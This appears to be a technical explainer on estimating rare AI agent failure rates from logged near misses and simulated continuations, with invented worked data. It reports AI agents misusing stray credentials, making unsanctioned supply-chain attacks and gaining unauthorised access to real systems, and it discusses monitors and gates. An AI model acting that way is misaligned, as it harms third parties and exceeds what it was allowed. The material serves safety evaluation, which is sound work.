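# Estimating Rare AI Agent Failures from Logged Near Misses and Simulated Continuations

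## What is multiplied, and why

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task over many steps. People who run agents at scale want to know how often they do something seriously harmful. If such failures are rare, the records of past runs contain few or none, and simply counting them gives a poor estimate. The evaluator can instead find the share of past runs in which the agent got into a position from which serious failure was possible, then simulate many new runs from copies of those positions and find the share that end in serious failure. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate of the failure rate. Nuclear engineers have long studied accident precursors in a similar way.

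### An agent and its near misses

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to repair broken software builds. An engineer gives it a failing build, and the agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and eventually reports that it has finished. One complete run is a *session*. The session's *log* stores the instructions, every command and its output, the state of the files at each step, and any reasoning the model wrote down.

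Suppose the agent opens a configuration file in one session and finds a password for the company's production database, left there by mistake. The agent doesn't need the password for its task. It might ignore the password, report it, or use it to log in to the database, perhaps because a test keeps failing for lack of data. Logging in counts as the failure here.

A *near-miss state* is the recorded situation at the first moment a session meets a rule fixed in advance, when failure is possible but has not happened. Here the rule might be "a credential outside the task has appeared in the input", which is first met when the password appears in the agent's input. Since only the first such moment counts, a session has at most one near-miss state, however many passwords the agent finds. Sessions that go on to fail also have near-miss states, unlike in the everyday sense of "near miss", and leaving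 them out would bias the estimates that follow.

A *continuation* is a new run that the evaluator simulates from a copy of a logged state, with fresh randomness. The evaluator restores the files, the conversation and the tools as they stood when the password appeared, and lets the agent carry on. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the second run need not repeat the first. Perhaps the agent reported the password in the original session, and in 50 continuations it reports it 47 times and uses it three times. The log alone could never have revealed those three. (OpenAI's deployment simulation is a relative of this step.)

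### What a clean record is worth

The *overall failure rate*, θ, is the chance that a session reaches a near-miss state and then fails. The obvious estimate is the number of logged failures divided by $N$, the number of sessions. The problem with this estimate is clearest when no failures were logged, because it is then zero, which nobody should believe. In that case, it is more useful to ask how large θ could be without making the absence of failures surprising.

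Assume that every session fails with the same probability θ, independently of the rest. One session passes without failure with probability $1-\theta$, and all $N$ of them do so with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which a clean record would have had a chance of exactly 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^N = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $N\ln(1-\theta) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small θ, $\ln(1-\theta)$ is very nearly $-\theta$, so

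$$\theta \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

With 100,000 clean sessions, the bound is 3 per 100,000, or about one in 33,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million sessions with no failures. The "95%" means that if the true rate θ is above 3/N, a clean record occurs less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that θ has a 95% probability of being below the bound. A clean record also cannot distinguish an agent that never fails from one whose failure rate is just under 3/N.

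*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After roughly 300,000 training episodes (runs), the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes of testing would still have had about a 6.5% chance of showing no falls. The paper also compared 50 versions of the agent from different points in training. Under random testing, 36 never failed, so the experimenter had no basis for choosing among them.

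A few observed failures may not be enough to estimate the failure rate accurately. For the humanoid, random testing needed 510,000 episodes for its estimate to be within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time. Uesato and colleagues needed only 15,000 when they favoured starting positions from which a fall was likely and corrected the estimate for that choice. Continuations also begin where failure is a real possibility, which makes each run far more informative, but they take those starting points from the logs.

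The 3/N rule also applies only to sessions like those in the record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### The identity

The split into two factors follows directly from the definition of conditional probability:

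$$P(\text{reach and fail}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{fail} \mid \text{reach})$$

The overall failure rate θ equals the reach frequency multiplied by the average conditional failure probability. The *reach frequency* is the share of sessions that enter a near-miss state. If $K$ of the $N$ logged sessions did so, $K/N$ estimates it. The conditional failure probability is the chance that a session fails once it is in such a state, and the evaluator estimates its average by simulation. Multiplying the two estimates gives the *product estimate* of θ.

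The identity is exact whether or not reaching a state and failing from it are related, but the rule must flag the danger before the harm occurs. If the coding agent deletes a production table without first encountering a stray credential, θ as defined here does not include that failure, and the evaluator has to add it separately or widen the rule.

Some near-miss states are more dangerous than others. One might have a comment next to the password telling readers not to touch it, while in another the build cannot pass without data that only the production database holds. So each state $i$ has its own *conditional failure probability*, $p_i$, and the second factor in the identity is μ, the average of these probabilities over states as they occur in practice. Uesato and colleagues similarly take a failure probability for each starting condition and average it over the conditions that the environment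 produces. The *between-state variance*, τ², measures how much the true $p_i$ differ, and would be zero if every state were equally dangerous.

An agent's risk per session is the probability that it reaches a dangerous situation multiplied by the probability that it fails once there, though people do quote one factor as though it were the risk. Suppose one agent meets a stray credential in 1% of its sessions and misuses it in 0.1% of those encounters, while a second meets one in only 0.01% of its sessions but misuses it half the time. The first agent looks 100 times worse if we compare only how often they meet a credential, and the second looks 500 times worse if we compare only how often they then misuse it. Multiplying the two factors gives one failure per 100,000 sessions for the first agent and five for the second.

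### Two published numbers from 2026

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published what amounts to a conditional rate. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's model in simulated cybersecurity challenges with a stated list of permitted targets. It measured how often the model instead attacked outside open-source projects to reach the target through software the target depends on. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and each ran five times with OpenAI's protective cyber classifiers switched off. Other models simulated all the tools, so nothing touched a real system.

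Most scenarios opened with a summary of earlier work in which every attempt had failed. These runs therefore started well into a task, as continuations do, but from a state written by a scenario writer rather than taken from a log. GPT-6 Astra reached the most severe stage, trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project, in 29% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs, and GPT-5.5, tested on a smaller set of scenarios, did so in none.

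The scenarios were written with guidance on what was likely to bring the behaviour out. That is sensible for studying the behaviour, but it leaves the reach frequency unknown, so 29% is not an estimate of the share of Astra's sessions that end this way. The rate also depends heavily on the mixture of states. On the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing, Astra reached the most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, ruling out anything not listed as in scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. Some runs ended because the budget ran out, which lowers the measured rates. Astra also often questioned whether its surroundings were real, and nobody knows how much that changed its conduct. OpenAI similarly cautions that error rates on its own deliberately hard safety tests "are not representative of average production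 traffic".

The other kind of number is a count of incidents among reviewed sessions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports a search through 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. The reviewers found three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is 4.3 affected runs, or 2.1 incidents, per 100,000 runs. Four of the six runs belonged to one incident and used the same scenario, so they are not the independent events that the 3/N derivation assumes.

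The choice of unit can matter more than this. AISI had an incident of its own in July, in which agents acted against real people and organisations during a test. It had run the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs. Someone who divides 19 by 122 and calls the result a failure rate per run has nearly doubled it. (AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to gauge how prevalent the behaviour was, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes. Prevalence across written scenarios is again a conditional rate.)

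Anthropic's figure already has the form of an overall failure rate, failures divided by sessions, but it comes from an unusual population. The agents had instructions to break into something, the safeguards that ship with the released models were off, and a misconfiguration had left some machines online although the prompt told the model they were offline. The figure also can't be split into its two factors, because Anthropic gives no count of the near misses, which here would be the runs in which Claude came upon a real outside system and left it alone.

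Estimating a failure rate from AISI's 29% would require multiplying it by how often agents in ordinary use reach situations like the 100 scenarios, and neither AISI's publication nor Anthropic's contains that frequency. Anthropic's 4.3 per 100,000 can't be used instead because it counts completed failures, so it already includes the conditional step. The two numbers also describe different models in different situations.

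### An invented data set

The following data are invented, with round numbers so that the arithmetic is easy to check by hand. The company with the coding agent has logs of 100,000 sessions. In 40 of them the agent reached a near-miss state. Two of those 40 sessions ended in failure, and no session failed by any other route. The evaluator ran 50 continuations from each of the 40 states, 2,000 in all, with these results:

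| Number of states | Continuations from each | Failures from each | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |

The evaluator knows the first three quantities in the next table exactly. The other four are properties of the agent and its surroundings, and the evaluator can only estimate them from the data.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invented data |
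|---|---|---|
| $N$ | number of logged sessions | 100,000 |
| $K$ | number of logged near-miss states | 40 |
| $m$ | continuations run from each state | 50 |
| $p_i$ | conditional failure probability of state $i$ | estimates of 0, 0.10 or 0.60 |
| μ | average of $p_i$ over states as they occur | estimate of 0.05 |
| τ² | variance of the true $p_i$ between states | above zero, to judge by the spread of the shares |
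| θ | overall failure rate | estimate of 2 per 100,000 |

The estimate of μ comes from 8 × 5 + 2 × 30 = 100 failures in 2,000 continuations, which is 0.05. The reach frequency is 40/100,000. The product estimate is therefore

$$\frac{40}{100{,}000} \times 0.05 = \frac{2}{100{,}000}$$

The numbers in this example are invented and were chosen so that direct counting gives the same answer, two failures in 100,000 sessions. But the direct count is based on only two events, while the product is based on 40 logged states and 100 simulated failures. At this rate, the company would have to log about five million sessions to collect 100 real failures.

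Those 100 simulated failures are much less informative than 100 independent real ones, though, because 60 of them come from just two states. If the two sessions behind those states had not reached a near-miss state, the evaluator would have had 38 states and 40 simulated failures, and the product estimate would have been 0.8 per 100,000 instead of 2. Also, by the 3/N rule with 50 continuations as $N$, a state that produced no failures could still have a conditional failure probability of up to about 6%, which is higher than the estimated average for all 40 states.

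## Defining a near-miss state and counting how often it is reached

The company found the 40 near-miss states in the invented data set by writing a rule and running a detector for it over the logs. Another rule or a worse detector would have produced a different count $K$, and the product estimate changes in proportion to $K$ unless the conditional failure probability changes to offset it. This stage involves no simulation, but a mistake here can easily halve or double the final estimate.

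### What counts as one session

The failure rate θ is a rate per session, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as one session. The coding agent may give up on a build and start over, or hand part of the job to a copy of itself. The company could count each attempt and each copy as a separate session, or count everything done for one failing build as a single session. Either definition works if the company uses it consistently to count $N$, $K$ and the failures. The result applies to future sessions of about the same length and kind. If the company later gives the agent much longer jobs, it will probably come across more passwords per session, and the old reach frequency will be too low.

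$N$ also has to include the sessions in which nothing happened. Suppose the company deletes half of those logs to save storage. The remaining logs contain all 40 near-miss states but only about 50,000 sessions, so the reach frequency appears to be 80 per 100,000, and the estimate doubles from 2 to 4.

The denominator can even change how agents compare. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline. Each model handled 50 requests four times, for a total of 200 sessions per model. The paper counts a near miss when the agent changed a booking without looking up something that the airline's policy depends on, but the booking still ended up as it should. For example, a customer asks to cancel and says they booked that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without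 checking the date, but the customer is telling the truth.

Near misses occurred in 4.0% to 8.5% of all sessions, depending on the model, and in 8.4% to 17.3% of the sessions in which the agent changed a booking. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen2.5-72b had almost the same rate over all sessions (6.0% and 6.1%), but over sessions with a booking change, Gemini's rate was 14.0% and Qwen's only 8.4%. Qwen changed bookings in 144 sessions and Gemini in 85, a difference Rabinovich and colleagues attribute to Qwen's excessive attempts to satisfy customers, some of which broke the policy. Those extra changes enlarged the denominator and made Qwen look more careful than it was, so a denominator that the agent's own behavior can inflate is a poor choice for comparing agents.

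### Writing the entry rule

The entry rule must use only what is in the log up to the moment at which it applies. Write $H_t$ for the log up to step $t$, and let $T$ be the first step at which $H_t$ meets the rule. (Probabilists call such a $T$ a *stopping time*.) The near-miss state is the situation at step $T$, and the conditional failure probability is the chance of failure given $H_T$. Averaging over sessions gives

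$$\theta = P(\text{the rule is met}) \times E\left[P(\text{fail} \mid H_T)\;\middle|\;\text{the rule is met}\right]$$

This is the identity from the previous section with the timing made explicit. It would fail if the rule used information from after step $T$. A continuation draws a new future from step $T$, and its failures are representative only if the evaluator picked the state without knowing what followed it in the original run.

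The rule for flagging a near-miss state should use only what the log contains up to and including that step. For example, it can flag the step where a credential outside the task appears in the input. It can't require that the agent found a password but did the right thing, because that depends on what the agent did next. Some uses of later information are harder to spot. If a language model reads the whole transcript and judges whether the session came close to disaster, its answer will depend partly on the ending. A search that starts from support tickets has the same problem, since people open tickets about things that went wrong. An evaluator can check for this by cutting each log off just after the flagged step and rerunning the detector. If the flag disappears or moves, the detector was using later information. The detector can use anything the model wrote before that step, including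 a remark that the password might be useful.

Only the first entry into a near-miss state in each session counts. Suppose the agent sees one password at step 12 and another at step 40. A continuation from step 12 runs to the end of the session, so it will often reach the second password, and any misuse of that password is already included in the failure probability at step 12. Counting step 40 separately would count those failures twice.

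For the coding agent, the written definition might be:

- *Session:* everything the agent does for one failing build, including retries and work by copies of itself.
- *Entry:* the first step at which the agent's input contains a credential that the task did not supply.
- *Failure:* the agent uses such a credential to log in to any system before the session ends.
- *End:* the agent reports that it has finished, or 24 hours pass.

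The evaluator should fix all four before running any continuations, because seeing the results could influence the choices. If 30 of the 40 states produce no failures, someone may argue that those 30 were never really dangerous and remove them. Removing them from both $K$ and the average failure rate leaves 10 states and 100 failures in 500 continuations, so the estimate is still 10/100,000 × 0.2, or 2 per 100,000. But the 30 states have not been shown to be safe, and any upper bound computed without them omits the risk they may carry. Removing them from the average but not from $K$ is worse, because it raises the estimate to 40/100,000 × 0.2, or 8 per 100,000. Someone may also dismiss the two worst states as flukes and remove them, which lowers the estimate. If the rule needs revising, the evaluator can develop it on last month's logs and apply the final version to this month's.

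### Sessions that ended in failure

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes near accidents as events that caused no damage or injury but could have done so under slightly different circumstances. This definition is sensible for collecting lessons, but it cannot serve as a rule for when a run enters a near-miss state because it depends on how the event ended.

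Suppose the two failed sessions came from the two most dangerous states. If the evaluator adopts this definition and drops those sessions, the estimate falls from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000, as it did in the previous section when those states were absent from the data.

Both failures came from those two states partly by chance, but this labelling also underestimates the failure rate on average. A session that reaches a state with failure probability $p$ survives with probability $1-p$, so the state contributes $p(1-p)$ on average when it should contribute $p$. The states most likely to lead to failure are therefore also the most likely to be left out of the count.

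The opposite mistake is to score each failed session as 1, because it did fail, and to use the simulated share for the rest. Each state then contributes $p + (1-p)p$ on average, which is nearly twice $p$ when $p$ is small. The next table compares the treatments in failures per 100,000 sessions. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which the simulated shares are the true probabilities and the same 40 sessions are rerun many times from their near-miss states.

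| Treatment of the two failed sessions | Invented data, both failures from the worst states | Average over many repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Run continuations from their states, as for the other 38 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Drop them | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Score each of them as 1 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The first row never uses the original endings. That leaves them free for checking the estimate afterwards.

The airline metric also selects by outcome. When a request calls for a check, the agent can make the check, skip it and break the policy, or skip it and comply by luck. Rabinovich and colleagues count only the lucky sessions because they wanted to find carelessness that ordinary scoring misses by comparing only the final bookings. But an agent whose careless sessions more often end badly would have fewer near misses by this measure. Across the six models, they found no clear relation between the near-miss rate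 and the rate of explicit policy violations, so the near-miss rate is no substitute for a failure rate. An entry rule for the same agents could be "the customer has asked for a change that depends on a fact the agent has not yet looked up". A session meets that rule before the agent has made or skipped the check.

### Two states on one path

The company may want a second, later rule as well. Suppose it applies when the agent writes a stray credential into a command but has not yet run the command. In the invented logs, 10 of the 40 sessions that found a credential got this far, and continuations from those 10 states failed 20% of the time. The two rules give

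$$\frac{40}{100{,}000}\times 0.05 = \frac{2}{100{,}000} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10}{100{,}000}\times 0.2 = \frac{2}{100{,}000}$$

Adding these estimates to get 4 failures per 100,000 would count the same 2 failures twice, because every session that misuses a credential first finds it and then writes it into a command. A quarter of the sessions that find a credential go on to write it into a command, and a fifth of those misuse it, which gives the earlier rule's 0.05 (0.25 × 0.2). The evaluator can use either rule, or use one to check the other.

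Different kinds of danger can also overlap. Suppose an agent finds a stray credential in 40 sessions and gains permission to delete cloud storage in 25, and 5 of these sessions include both events. It is safest to use one combined rule that marks a near-miss state at whichever event comes first. This gives 60 near-miss states instead of 65, because the 5 sessions with both events are counted once. The evaluator then runs each continuation to the end of the session and counts either kind of failure. If the company wants separate figures for the two dangers, the evaluator can label each failed continuation by what went wrong first, and the two figures will add up to the total.

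### How the nuclear precursor programme counted

Nuclear regulators had a double-counting problem that was harder to fix. In 1979, shortly after an accident severely damaged a reactor core at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is an event, such as a loss of outside power or a failed pump, that could lead to severe core damage if other things also went wrong. The law already required plants to report such events, so the programme had something like a log to work from. In 1982, Novak sent a licensing appeal board the summary of the programme's first study in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*. The analysts screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, chose 529 for detailed review and accepted 169 as precursors.

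Their entry rule was a list of criteria. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, gives six, including any instance of two or more failures, any complete loss of outside power, and any other event that the reviewer thought, from experience, could matter. Reviewers treated the list as guidance and relied heavily on judgement. The programme also kept changing its screening. From 1987 the main report left out events whose calculated chance of core damage was below one in a million, and from 1988 another NRC office did the first screening, using criteria aimed more at regulatory issues than at risk. Because of these changes and others in the models, Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the reports. A company that rewrites its entry rule with each new version of its agent would have the same problem, because a fall in $K$ could come from the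 change in the agent or the change in the rule.

The one-in-a-million threshold barely changed the totals. It excluded 30 of the 63 events in 1987, which together would have added less than 0.00003 expected accidents. An evaluator who excludes states because their calculated danger is small can limit the loss to a known amount, but excluding states according to how they ended provides no such limit.

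For each precursor, the analysts estimated a *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given the event as it occurred, which is the programme's counterpart of $p_i$. They couldn't rerun a reactor from a saved state, so they used event trees, diagrams that branch at each safety system according to whether it works. According to *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, they assigned each system that had actually failed the probability that operators would not have recovered it, and they assigned anything else that might have gone wrong a random failure probability. The recovery figures were partly guesswork. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) reports that the first study assumed a 90% chance of repair if staff could easily fix the fault from the control room and 50% if they had to go to the equipment. The industry's own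 Institute of Nuclear Power Operations recalculated the probabilities using different judgements. For the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, the study's probability was 0.39 and the institute's was less than 0.004.

To estimate an accident rate, the programme added up the conditional probabilities and divided by the years of reactor operation. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, write out the reasoning behind this sum, and it is the product estimate in another form:

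$$\frac{K}{N}\times\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i$$

With one state per session, the sum has no built-in bias. The programme's sum tends to come out too high, partly because it could include several precursors from the same path. The summary that Novak forwarded describes two calculations. After an upset at a plant, the analysts estimated how likely the safety systems were to fail. If a safety system was found broken when there had been no upset, they estimated how likely one was while the system stayed broken.

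Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years on average, and its backup generators are out of order 1% of the time, independently of the power supply. In 1,000 reactor-years there will be about 100 losses of power, and about one of them will happen while the generators are out of order, causing an accident. An analyst who scores each loss of power at 0.01 gets the correct total of 1. An analyst who looks only at the generators finds that they were out of order for ten years in total, expects one loss of power in that time, and also gets 1. Adding the two totals gives 2 expected accidents because it counts the same accident twice.

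Real accidents added to the excess, as when the first study gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1. Wheatley and colleagues object that the relief valve that stuck open there might have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had complained much earlier about adding actual failures to probabilities. Basin and colleagues mention the alternative of counting only the first part of the Three Mile Island sequence as the precursor and treating the rest as a matter of chance. An evaluator does the same by running continuations from a failed session's near-miss state.

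Some of the double counting is easy to avoid. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) says that when a reactor trip and broken equipment coincide, analysts calculate a probability for each and keep only the higher. This works within one event but not across separate events, such as a power loss in March and a generator fault in June.

Statisticians also proposed replacements for the plain sum, including estimators by Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a 1998 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared all three with the sum on events from 1990 to 1993 to find out how much the upward bias matters. Since nobody knows the true accident rate, the comparison could only show how far the methods differ. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for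 rare event frequencies*, tested several such estimators by simulation, where the true rate is known because the experimenter sets it. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, used a Bayesian method to estimate the same quantity. Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996), in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, reviewed the programme's methods and judged the programme useful, but asked for more care in interpreting the results.

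Evaluators of AI agents mostly don't need these corrections. A session log records the order of events, so the first-entry rule can assign each session at most one state, and evaluators can then safely use the plain sum. Nuclear analysts, by contrast, had separate reports about faults that could stay hidden for months, with no natural beginning or end.

### Missed states and false alarms

100,000 logs are too many to read by hand, so a detector has to apply the entry rule. The detector can be a text search, a program or another language model. Its *recall* is the share of true near-miss states that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct.

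Low recall makes the estimate too low. If the detector found 40 states and its recall is 80%, there were probably about 50, and

$$\frac{50}{100{,}000}\times 0.05 = \frac{2.5}{100{,}000}$$

This correction assumes that the missed states are as dangerous as the found ones, which may not be true. A password split across two files is harder to detect than one in plain text, and an agent that puts the pieces together may be more likely to use it. If the ten missed states had an average failure probability of 0.10, the true figure would be 3 per 100,000. According to its foreword, the first precursor study might also have overlooked precursors in its screening, which would make the estimate too low.

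It is better to set the detector to flag too many states than too few, provided that the evaluator runs continuations from all of them. Suppose the detector flags 20 harmless sessions along with the 40 genuine states, and none of the harmless sessions' continuations fails. There are now 60 states and 100 failures in 3,000 continuations, so the estimate is 60/100,000 × 0.033, which is still 2 per 100,000. The false alarms only waste 1,000 runs. But if the evaluator counts them in $K$ and takes the average failure probability from the 40 genuine states alone, the estimate rises to 60/100,000 × 0.05, or 3 per 100,000.

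Rabinovich and colleagues measured both kinds of error. One researcher labelled about 400 sessions by hand, half from each of two agents, and found near misses in 7% of each agent's sessions. The team then tested several automatic detectors. A program written by Claude Sonnet 4 found every near miss and raised no false alarms. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but most of its flags were wrong, so it put the rates at 17% and 20%. When Claude Sonnet 4 searched the session histories directly, it reported exactly 7% for one agent, but only because false alarms offset the 22% of near misses it had missed. An evaluator who checked only the total would have accepted that detector, even though the simulated continuations need to start from the right states. The perfect score was based on only about 28 labelled near misses, so by the 3/N rule, a detector that misses one in ten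 could have achieved it.

Measuring recall is harder when the states are rare. If an evaluator reads 3,000 unflagged sessions at random and finds no missed state, the missed share could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 100 missed states in the whole log. It is more efficient to focus the reading on sessions that scored just below the flagging threshold. A second detector that works on a different principle also helps. If it finds 30 states, 24 of which are among the original 40, the original detector's estimated recall is 24 out of 30, or 80%. The evaluator should also add the six new states to the set. If both detectors tend to miss the same obscure cases, though, true recall is lower than 80%, and comparing them won't reveal this.

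### Failures that bypass the rule

Because θ leaves out sessions that fail without meeting the entry rule, such as those in which the coding agent guesses a default password or deletes a production table using permissions it legitimately holds, the company's total failure rate is a sum of two terms:

$$\theta_{\text{total}} = \theta + \theta_{\text{bypass}}$$

Only the original log provides direct evidence about $\theta_{\text{bypass}}$. In the invented data no session failed by another route, so the estimate is zero and the 3/N rule gives a 95% upper bound of 3 per 100,000. This bound is larger than the product estimate of 2 per 100,000, and running more continuations cannot lower it. Reporting only the product estimate therefore leaves out the least understood part of the risk. The bound also holds only if the company would have detected any bypassing failure in the log. If it detects only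 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/0.8, or about 3.8 per 100,000.

Lists of dangerous situations drawn up in advance can have gaps, even in the nuclear industry, which has worked on them for decades. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's risk models missed 30% of the non-negligible precursor events in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

The evaluator can shrink the bypass term by widening the entry rule. Suppose a broader rule covers any session in which the agent holds or sees any credential, and 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions meet it. This rule catches misuse of the agent's own permissions, which the narrower rule missed, but may still miss failures involving guessed passwords. Most of the added states are nearly harmless, however. If the average failure probability falls to 0.001, running 50 continuations from each state takes 100,000 runs to produce the same 100 simulated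 failures that 2,000 runs produced before. The broadest possible rule applies at the first step of every session. No failure can bypass it, but the conditional failure probability then equals the overall failure rate, so the evaluator must again wait for rare failures in ordinary runs.

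## Running new continuations from a logged state

The evaluator runs continuations from the 40 near-miss states to estimate μ, the average conditional failure probability. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely these runs match what would really have happened from the same states. The difference between the simulated and real failure probabilities is the *simulator error*, and running more continuations does not reduce it.

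### Restoring the state

The coding agent's state includes the conversation so far (with any reasoning the model could still see), the files, the tools and running programs, and the agent's permissions. If the evaluator leaves one of these out, the agent restarts in a different situation, which could be safer or more dangerous than the real one.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leaving out the workspace files. One agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, then a second agent took over its workspace. The second agent broke the sandbox's rules in 11.5% of these live handovers. Restarting it from a copy of the workspace saved at the handover gave almost the same rate, about 12%, but starting it in a clean workspace gave 17.8%.

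The easiest way to restore files is from a copy, or *snapshot*, saved at the right moment. In a larger experiment, Zhao and colleagues took a snapshot before every step that an automatic monitor scored as risky. This took about three seconds per snapshot and 61 megabytes per session. If the company saved no snapshots, the evaluator has to rebuild the state by rerunning the logged commands.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, rebuilt states this way to find where coding agents' failed runs had gone wrong. They started a fresh container (an isolated copy of the task's software environment), ran the recorded commands in order, and after each one compared the output and the changed files with the record. They ignored harmless differences, such as timestamps and temporary file names, and dropped the run at the first other mismatch. They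 rebuilt 70 of 94 runs. The commands in the other 24 had printed values that change each time they are run. The containers had no network access, so runs in which an agent downloads packages or queries live services would probably be harder to rebuild.

Dropping states can bias the estimate, because the states that are hardest to rebuild may also be the most dangerous. Suppose the evaluator can't restore the two worst states in the invented data. The other 38 contribute 0.8 failures per 100,000 sessions. The missing two could add between 0 and 2, since each has a failure probability between 0 and 1. The evaluator should therefore report a range of 0.8 to 2.8 per 100,000, before allowing for sampling error, rather than assume the missing states resemble the others.

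Restoring only the files may not be enough to continue a run. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that the usual way of copying a container, which is to stop it, save it and relaunch it, discards whatever its programs held in memory. If the coding agent had a test server running in the background, it will no longer be running after the relaunch. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the running processes together with the files. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes another, which saves time by skipping snapshots after commands that only read files. It reruns those commands during a restore.

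The runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) rechecks an agent's permissions when it copies a saved state and removes any that have expired or been revoked. This is good security practice, but it can make a continuation safer than the original session. The company in our example has probably also changed the leaked password since then, so the evaluator should restore the old password in a sealed copy of the database, where a continuation can log in without touching the real one.

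We can put a limit on the damage from imperfect restoration. Let γ be the largest difference, over all the near-miss states, between the probabilities that restored and real runs give to any outcome. (Statisticians call this difference the *total variation distance*.) A result that Zhao and colleagues prove then implies

$$|\theta_{\text{sim}}-\theta| \le \gamma\,\frac{K}{N}$$

where $\theta_{\text{sim}}$ is the failure rate that endless continuations would give, taking the reach frequency $K/N$ as known. If γ is 0.01, the error is at most 0.4 per 100,000. If γ is 0.05, it could be 2 per 100,000, which is as large as the estimate itself. Nobody can read γ off the logs, but the formula shows that restoration has to be very accurate when most near misses end harmlessly.

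### Running and grading

The continuations should use the same model version as the logs, with the same system prompt, tool descriptions and sampling settings. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a matching name doesn't guarantee the same version. If the logs include the random seeds (the numbers that determine the model's random choices), the evaluator can rerun some logged steps and check whether they produce the same text. Zhao and colleagues reproduced 99 of 99 logged sessions this way. When they changed only the low-level code that does the model's arithmetic, they could reproduce 2 of the 99, and when they changed the numerical precision, they could reproduce 1. A mismatch doesn't prove that the failure rate has changed, since a different seed would also change the text, but the evaluator then needs another way to check the settings.

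The evaluator needs a new seed for each continuation. Reusing the logged seed may reproduce the original session, and 50 copies of one run are no more informative than one. Stored model responses cause the same problem if the software returns them instead of sampling again.

A continuation should end when the real session would have ended. The coding agent has a 24-hour limit, so if the password appeared three hours into the session, the continuation gets at most 21 hours. Shen and colleagues similarly give each continuation only the steps that remained in the original run. They also ran some with the full number of steps, to see how much of the change in success came from having fewer steps. If a continuation crashes because of a fault in the test equipment, they rerun it instead of counting it as a success or a failure.

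The evaluator should then grade the continuations by the same rule as the logs. Suppose engineers confirm every suspected failure in the logs, but an automatic grader handles the continuations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The grader would add about 19 false failures to the 100 real ones, raising the estimate from 2 to 2.4 per 100,000. The false failures would mostly come from the 30 states that had no real failures, so reading the flagged runs from those states is a good way to find the problem.

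### When a person or monitor stopped the logged run

Sometimes a monitor or an engineer stops the agent after it has found a password. The session still has a near-miss state, and the evaluator should run continuations from it as usual. The evaluator must decide whether θ should describe the agent with its safeguards or the agent alone, and leave the monitor on during the continuations only if θ includes the safeguards. Only an estimate that includes the safeguards can be compared with the number of failures in the logs.

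Suppose the 2,000 continuations in the invented data ran without a monitor, and the company then adds one that catches 80% of forbidden logins. If the monitor ends the session, 20 of the 100 failures remain, and the estimate falls to 0.4 per 100,000. If the monitor only blocks the command and every blocked agent tries once more, with the same 80% chance of being caught, 36 failures remain, and the estimate is 0.72 per 100,000.

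Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of monitor in a coding sandbox. They logged 7,200 sessions in which nothing blocked the agent, then predicted how often it would break the rules under two stricter settings, or *gates*, that refuse risky commands but let the agent try again. They ran continuations from the point at which each gate would first have refused a command:

| Way of predicting the share of sessions with a violation | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
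|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gate | 34% | 34% |
| Treat each refusal as the end of the session | 24% | 10% |
| Run continuations in which the agent can retry | 28% | 16% |
| Actual result with the gate running | 29% | 17% |

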